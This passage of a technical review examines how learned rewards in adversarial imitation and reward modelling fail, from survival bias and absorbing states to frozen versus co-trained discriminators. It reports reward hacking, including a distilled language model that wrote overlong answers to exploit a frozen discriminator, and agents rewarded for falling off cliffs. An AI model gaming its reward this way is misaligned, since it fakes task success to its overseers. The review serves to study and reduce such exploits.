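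*Beyond Imitation* (2025) describes the same incentive in text generation. When a language model is rewarded with the log-probability of each token it writes, the reward is never positive. If the end-of-text token is at least as probable as any other, the model gets the highest total reward by stopping immediately.

### When a better discriminator makes things worse

The log-odds did best in the gridworlds because they can reward good steps and penalise bad ones. But their average depends on how easily the discriminator recognises the policy. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the discriminator usually recognises the policy easily early in training, which makes most rewards negative and encourages the agent to end the episode.

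Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, describe a case where this matters for safety. Their simulator removes a vehicle when it crashes or leaves the road. A stronger discriminator gives the policy lower rewards, so the policy has less reason to avoid a crash. Earlier work added a constant 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead add

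$$c(n)=\tilde r_{\text{target}}-\tilde r_{\text{mean}}(n),$$

where the last term is the policy's average reward in training round *n*. The average therefore stays at the chosen target however accurate the discriminator becomes.

With the same driving model, this change cut collisions between vehicles from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset, and the collision rate from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. But on the second dataset, the vehicles ended up farther from where the recorded drivers had gone. Raising the target too far generally had this effect, because staying on the road became worth more than driving like a person. An offset can thus replace one bias with another, and its best value was 9 on one dataset and 33 on the other.

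Kostrikov and colleagues address this by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, to both the demonstrations and the policy's experience. The discriminator can then score what follows the end of an episode. If experts finish quickly, it learns to score the absorbing state highly, and the agent no longer loses reward by finishing. In the large comparison by Orsini and colleagues, GAIL's reward had a clear advantage on tasks where good behaviour prolongs the episode. Adding absorbing states removed that advantage, which suggests that much of it had come from the reward's bias toward long episodes rather than from imitation.

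The absorbing state can itself produce false positives. This state looks the same however the episode ended, so an agent that opens the wrong door arrives in a state that the discriminator has learned to associate with experts. Jena and colleagues found that this method succeeded in 26% of GoToDoor episodes, compared with 97% for the log-odds. Their version also learned slowly, so the shared end state may not explain the whole gap.

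Żołna and colleagues avoid survival bias by rewarding the policy only once, when it ends the episode with Done. The reward is −log(1 − *D*), calculated from the whole trajectory. Because this reward is positive and running out of time gives 0, the policy has a reason to finish. With log *D*, every finished episode would get a negative reward, so the policy would do better by never choosing Done.

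### What the discriminator has to see

If a success and a failure look the same to the discriminator, they earn the same reward under any rule for converting its score into reward. For example, one instruction in BabyAI's PutNextLocal level is "put the green ball next to the red key". The ball and key end up side by side whether the agent moves the ball, as instructed, or the key. A discriminator given only the last frame has to score both outcomes the same.

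If half of the policy's episodes end with the key moved to the ball and the rest visibly fail, the ideal score for the final frame is 1/1.5, or 0.67. That score is above AGILE's threshold, so those episodes would earn full reward even though the policy moved the wrong object.

The PickupLoc level has a similar problem. "In front of you" refers to where the agent stood at the start, and by the end it has moved. GoToLocal needs no memory, since the last frame shows which object the agent has reached. GridLU's instructions need none either, because they describe arrangements of blocks and never how the agent should produce them. AGILE can therefore judge single frames, but it would fail on an instruction such as "move the red circle one cell to the left".

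Żołna and colleagues gave the discriminator whole trajectories and a memory so that it could handle instructions that depend on earlier events. This discriminator trains only on full trajectories, so its scores for unfinished ones are unreliable, which is another reason to reward the policy only at the last step.

The network may still have trouble learning to remember a decisive event from more than 20 steps earlier, because corrections during training reach back only that far. The trajectory also doesn't include anything the agent never saw.

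More input isn't always better, because it gives the discriminator more ways to recognise the policy by its style. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators that couldn't see actions did almost as well as those that could, and did better on a door-opening task with human demonstrations. Bahdanau and colleagues expect a related difficulty if AGILE moves from a full view of the grid to first-person cameras. The discriminator would have to ignore differences in viewpoint between the examples and the agent's images, and any visible parts of the agent's body.

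Camera coverage matters most when the policy observes more than the discriminator, as in the out-of-view exploits by simulated robot arms. Konstantinidis and colleagues deliberately let their policy observe everything within 50 metres of the vehicle, while limiting the discriminator to 30 metres. The shorter range saves computation and focuses the discriminator on the vehicle's surroundings, but the discriminator cannot assess whether the vehicle is reacting sensibly to traffic 40 metres ahead.

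### Ending episodes and scoring unfinished ones

Two BabyAI experiments by Żołna and colleagues show how much these choices affect success. In the first, they removed the rule that Done ends an episode. They used an eighth of the demonstrations and their best method, which combines swapped instructions with the Done Detector.

| Does Done end the episode? | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
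| Yes | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| No | 63.8% | 47.3% | 15.9% |

Harder learning is a more likely cause of such a collapse than exploitation. Żołna and colleagues explain that ending episodes early lets the agent complete more of them in the same number of steps, which gives both networks more varied data. Training stopped after 48 hours if the agent had not mastered the level, so slower learning would also have meant a lower final score. An agent that cannot stop must also avoid undoing its work. For example, after putting the ball next to the key at step 15, it might pick the ball up again before the discriminator scores the result.

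Exploitation remains possible because a longer episode gives the agent more time to produce something the discriminator wrongly accepts. The experiment cannot rule this out because the paper does not report the rewards for failed episodes.

In the second experiment, Żołna and colleagues also trained plain GAIL on unfinished trajectories. Success fell on all three levels, by 5.1 percentage points on GoToLocal, 2.9 on PickupLoc and 9.9 on PutNextLocal. False positives are a more plausible cause here, because the unfinished demonstrations counted as positive examples. In PutNextLocal, these include demonstrations in which the expert has picked up the ball but not yet moved it.

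But the labels could also have slowed learning without producing any exploit. The start of a demonstration often looks like the start of a failed attempt, and Żołna and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had trouble telling them apart. If the same behaviour appears equally often with both labels, its ideal score is 0.5, which gives the policy little indication of what to change. Either explanation fits the drops. Checking whether the agent had begun to choose Done too early, and what reward it received when it did, would help to decide between them.

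## What changes when the discriminator stops learning

An exploit keeps earning reward for as long as the policy trains against a frozen discriminator, but if the discriminator keeps training on the policy's behaviour, each exploit should become a negative example and lose its reward. Singh and colleagues compared the two arrangements on the same tasks with real robots, but success rates alone could not show whether the frozen classifier's failures were exploits. A few other experiments make the same comparison in simulation and with language models.

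### Simulated robots with fixed negative examples

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), Fu and colleagues compared the two on three single tasks without language. One was the four-legged robot's 3-metre crawl ("Ant" in the table below). In the others, a point had to move through a small maze, and a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target. Both methods received the same 1,000 examples of success for the maze, 500 for the ant and 10,000 for the arm. For negative examples, the frozen classifier used an equal number of states from a random policy, while VICE used states from the current policy.

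The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs. The last column is for a policy that received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The maze results varied too much between runs to support a firm comparison. On the other two tasks, the frozen classifier failed and VICE succeeded.

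VICE also did better than the true reward on those two tasks. The true reward has no false positives, so removing exploits cannot be VICE's only advantage. Fu and colleagues attribute the result to shaping, meaning the learned reward guides the robot before it reaches the goal. The frozen classifier may have failed because it gave little guidance, since it could tell successes from a random policy's states without learning anything about the states in between. In the pusher task, the final distances under the frozen classifier hardly varied between runs, which could mean that the arm barely moved the cylinder. The paper describes no exploit states that would show whether the policy fooled the classifier or just got too little guidance from it.

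The two methods also differ in more than their negative examples. VICE's discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{f(s,a)}{f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where *f* is learned and π(*a* | *s*) is the policy's own probability of the action. The frozen classifier has no such term.

These results are for a version of VICE that asks for success at every step. Another version asks for success at least once, and gives a trajectory the probability

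$$1-\prod_t(1-p_t),$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the estimated probability of success at step *t*. This treats the estimates at different steps as independent, which makes small errors add up. An agent that waits for 13 steps in a failed state with an estimate of 0.3 gets 1 − 0.7¹³, or 0.99, as much as one step in a state that the model is almost certain about. Continued training can lower the 0.3, but a frozen classifier will give it every time. The frozen classifier did do worse on the ant task in this version, but its runs varied too widely to attribute the change to this effect.

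### A language model that wrote longer and longer answers

A clearer comparison comes from distillation, in which a small "student" language model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as students. Their method is called Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD. The discriminator reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score *D*, which here can be any number. For each prompt *x*, it learns to score the teacher's answer *y*<sub>T</sub> above the student's answer *y*<sub>S</sub> by minimising

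$$-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The student then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers with higher scores.

To test a frozen discriminator, Chi and colleagues first trained a student to copy the teacher's answers. They then held the student fixed while a discriminator trained on its answers for two passes through the data. Next, they froze the discriminator and trained the student on the discriminator's score. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, they saw no such reward hacking over thousands of steps.

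This fits the explanation that the discriminator makes errors on answers unlike its training data. Students that only copied the teacher wrote answers about as long as the teacher's, so the frozen discriminator had probably seen few rambling answers and had not learned to score them low. A co-trained discriminator receives the longer answers as negative examples as soon as the student starts writing them.

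The positive examples are the teacher's answers, though, so the discriminator measures resemblance to the teacher. An overlong answer is a false positive in the sense that it doesn't match how the teacher writes, but it may still do what the prompt asked. The experiment doesn't show how many of the answers also failed to follow the instruction.

Co-training did not keep the answers at the teacher's length either. On the main test set, answers from the three Qwen2.5 students averaged 322 to 345 tokens before training and 414 to 439 afterwards. Chi and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report partly by whether the answers were an acceptable length, so other checkpoints may have been worse. Length is easy for a discriminator to detect, so a fully corrected one should have penalised the excess. Either the correction was incomplete or the longer answers had other qualities that outweighed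 their length.

A discriminator that keeps learning must also produce a useful reward. When Chi and colleagues started adversarial training without first preparing the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by copying alone. With preparation, it scored 50.8. Using a larger discriminator lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

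### Failures that drop out of the negative examples

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's current answers. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure can disappear from these answers while the student can still produce it. When an exploit disappears this way, training no longer keeps its score low.

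They show that the ideal score for an answer under GAD's loss is

$$\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where τ is the teacher's probability of giving that answer, *q* is its share of the negative examples, and *c* is the same for every answer to a prompt. Suppose there are three kinds of answer, and the student has recently almost stopped hallucinating. The percentages below are invented. The last two columns leave out *c*, which does not affect the comparison between answers.

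| Answer | Teacher | Student now | Student recently | Ideal score, current answers only | Ideal score, half older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 60% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Hallucinated | 1% | 0.1% | 40% | 2.30 | −3.00 |
| Refusal | 9% | 39.9% | 20% | −1.49 | −1.20 |

If all the negatives are current answers, the ideal discriminator gives hallucinations the highest score, because the student produces them less often than the teacher does. In theory this does little harm, since their scoring advantage disappears once hallucinations return to 1% of the student's answers. In practice the discriminator takes time to catch up, and the student can overshoot that 1%. If half the negatives are older answers, hallucinations get the lowest score.

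Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on its new answers. Their method beat GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three language models as judges, and four sets of prompts. The average gains were between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points, depending on the student and the judge.

Before each of 748 updates in one run, the discriminator was also tested on how well it could tell the current student's answers from the teacher's. It did worse than chance, preferring the student's answer more often than the teacher's, six times with GAD and once with the pool. The student fooled the discriminator at those points, but the student's answers were not necessarily bad.

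The pool holds only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, so it no longer contains failures that the student stopped producing 20 steps earlier. The gains may come more from smoother training than from retaining old exploits, and Ma and colleagues did not track any particular failure to see whether it returned. AGILE's buffer serves a similar purpose and also covers only a small part of training.

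### AGILE's discriminator as a fixed reward

A frozen discriminator can provide the reward for training new policies without more examples. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this in GridLU-Relations. After training the policy and discriminator together, they made all red squares immovable. Most instructions were still possible. For instance, the agent could put a red square above a blue circle by moving the circle. But the policy's success rate on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%.

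They then froze the discriminator and continued training the policy on its reward in the changed environment. The success rate rose to 69.3%, recovering 38% of the earlier drop.

The test was favourable to AGILE's discriminator because it judges only the image, and a finished arrangement looks the same whether or not red squares can move. But the change affected which grids the policy was likely to produce. A policy that can no longer lift the red square may leave the blue circle in places where the old policy seldom left it, and the discriminator's 99.5% accuracy was measured on the old policy's states.

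The policy may have recovered no further for at least three reasons. Some instructions had become impossible, others required a solution that the policy had trouble finding, and some near misses may have earned a reward that no further training could remove. Bahdanau and colleagues did not report false positives under the frozen reward or train a policy on the true reward in the changed environment. If such a policy had also stopped near 69%, the frozen discriminator would not be the cause.

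### Rewards in unfamiliar houses

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu and colleagues tested frozen rewards across a much larger change. They built 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with instructions such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed". The agent received four small images of its surroundings, one in each direction, with every object labelled by type.

Their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), uses ten demonstrations per task. In each round, it uses a full map of the house to compute the best possible policy for the current reward. It then raises the reward where the demonstrations go more often than that policy and lowers it where the policy goes more often. A state with a wrongly high reward immediately attracts the computed policy, so the next update lowers that reward. After training, the reward stays fixed, and the researchers compute the best policy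 for it in houses not used in training.

The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs. "Cloning" is a policy trained to copy the best actions directly. "GAIL" replaces LC-RL's reward with a co-trained discriminator but computes the policy in the same way. The last row shows results for a reward network trained on the true reward values, which would not be available in practice.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
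|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| GAIL | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Trained on true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The learned rewards transferred much better than the cloned policy. In new houses, LC-RL kept more than half of its training success, while cloning kept about a fifth. But the comparison favours the rewards, because the exact solver has a map of the new house and the cloned policy does not. When Fu and colleagues replaced the solver with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that has to explore, LC-RL's success in new houses fell to 8.0%, about the same as cloning.

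GAIL and LC-RL performed equally well in training, but GAIL's performance dropped more in new houses. Fu and colleagues explain that a GAIL discriminator does not correspond to the true reward. Once frozen, it reflects how often the last policy visited each state in the training houses, which is irrelevant in new ones.

They also tried AGILE, with ρ = 25%. It succeeded on 18.0% of training tasks and 15.1% of tasks in new houses, but never on a training task that required moving an object. These results are weak evidence about AGILE's discriminator, because the policy was trained with DQN, and LC-RL's finished reward also did badly with DQN.

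In tasks that involved moving an object, the frozen rewards often gave false positives, rewarding the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. The reward network may have lacked the information to tell the difference because, unlike the cloned policy, it had no separate input for whether the agent was holding the object. An exact solver will find such a state if the house contains one, because it does not rely on discovering it by chance.

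By contrast, smaller errors in the reward seem to hurt a weak learner more than an exact one. Fu and colleagues gave DQN an extra reward that pointed it along the best route. With this help, the network trained on true rewards reached 57.5% in new houses, but LC-RL reached only 14.9%. They suggest that LC-RL's reward contains many small, spurious variations, which don't distract a solver that already knows about the large reward at the goal, but an agent that hasn't yet found the goal can get stuck on them. Without the extra reward, even the network trained on true rewards reached only 9.2%, so poor exploration was enough to cause failure in that case.

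### Vision-language models that never saw the policy

Large models trained on images and text offer a reward without any adversarial training. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a caption into lists of numbers, or embeddings, which are similar when the two match. They kept its weights frozen. If *f*(*o*) is the embedding of the agent's view and *g*(*l*) that of goal *l*, the model estimates the probability that the agent has reached the goal as

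$$p=\frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)},$$

where the sum runs over a fixed set of goals that includes *l*, and τ is now a constant that sets how sharply the model distinguishes between them. The agent gets a reward of 1 when *p* exceeds a threshold, and the episode then ends.

This estimate measures which goal the view resembles most, not whether the agent has achieved any of them. Suppose there are ten goals, τ is 0.01, and the view has a similarity of 0.25 to the instructed goal and 0.20 to each of the other nine. The estimate is then 0.94, even if the agent has achieved none of the goals.

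Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated home, and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The model's reward and the true reward rose together. Within their training budget, they saw no reward hacking, which they defined as the true reward falling while the model's reward kept rising. This definition would miss an exploit that only stopped the true reward from improving. The steady gap between the two rewards is hard to interpret because they measured the model's reward during training and the true reward on held-out tasks. Larger versions of the model, up to 1.4 billion parameters, judged recorded episodes more accurately and trained better agents.

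*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* reports much worse results with two other frozen reward models, Pixl2R and a variant of ELLM. The researchers trained the models on expert play, then used them to reward agents in three long tasks with rare true rewards: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a sequence of errands in the gridworld Minigrid, and the survival game Crafter. The agents scored 49% and 41% lower than an agent with only an exploration bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first task is to fetch a key and leave the room, the agents earned reward for falling off cliffs.

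The researchers traced many of these errors to how the models compare a trajectory with an instruction. The models gave high scores when the trajectory was played backwards, when "do not" was added to the instruction, and when the trajectory covered only the first of two tasks.

The paper's finding that false positives do more harm than false negatives rests partly on a separate experiment. The researchers started from a perfect reward for each step of the task. In one version they removed the reward from *x*% of the rewarded states, and in the other they added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering *x*% of the map. The added rewards lowered the final score more, but equal percentages did not produce equal numbers of errors. If a map has 1,000 locations and ten of them have rewards, 10% means one missing reward in the first version and 100 false ones in the second. The researchers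 also acknowledge that tasks with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm of false positives.

Their remedy gives a reward only once, when the model's score passes a high threshold, and subtracts the share of steps on which the previous policy passed it:

$$\max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score}\ge\hat q]-\text{share},\,0\big).$$

If the reward model counts falling off a cliff as "climbing the ladder" on 40% of steps, the reward for that instruction drops to 0.6. The subtraction has a little of the effect of co-training, because it lowers the reward for a signal that the policy triggers often. But it lowers the reward for both real successes and exploits, and the model never learns to tell them apart.

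| Reward for the agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, given once above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| The same, minus the share | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, plus exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, giving the reward only once accounted for most of the improvement. This may help explain why Baumli and colleagues saw so little trouble, since their agents could also collect a reward only once per episode and their tasks were shorter. In Crafter, even with the full remedy, the agent performed far worse than one trained with the exploration bonus.

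More recent robot reward models make similar mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward*, a toy held above a towel received the score for a completed task. This resembles the error in the simulated houses, where the agent reached the destination without letting go. A stricter threshold, such as *VLAW*'s, removes only errors the model is unsure about. It would have done little about the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*, because the *RoboReward* model scored them as highly as successes.

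### Co-trained discriminators that judge only resemblance

Continued training can only correct a discriminator towards what its positive examples represent. Two recent methods for training sequence generators use human work as the positive examples and a separate reward for the task.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to add chords to a melody while someone is playing it. A fixed reward measures how well the chords fit the melody, but a model trained on that reward alone can exploit it by repeating a few safe chords. A discriminator trained alongside the model learns to tell its music from human music, so repetitive accompaniment becomes easy to recognise and loses reward. The discriminator guards against exploits of the fixed reward but cannot replace it, because music can sound human and still not fit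 the melody.

*VARL* (2026) separates the two roles more strictly. Its discriminator receives only outputs that have passed a verifier, and it also trains on older samples, as in Ma and colleagues' method. Since every negative example has passed, the discriminator cannot lower its loss by duplicating the verifier and has to find other differences from human work. But outputs that fail the verifier never become negative examples. A failed output that looks human could therefore score highly however long the discriminator trains, so the verifier has to withhold the reward.
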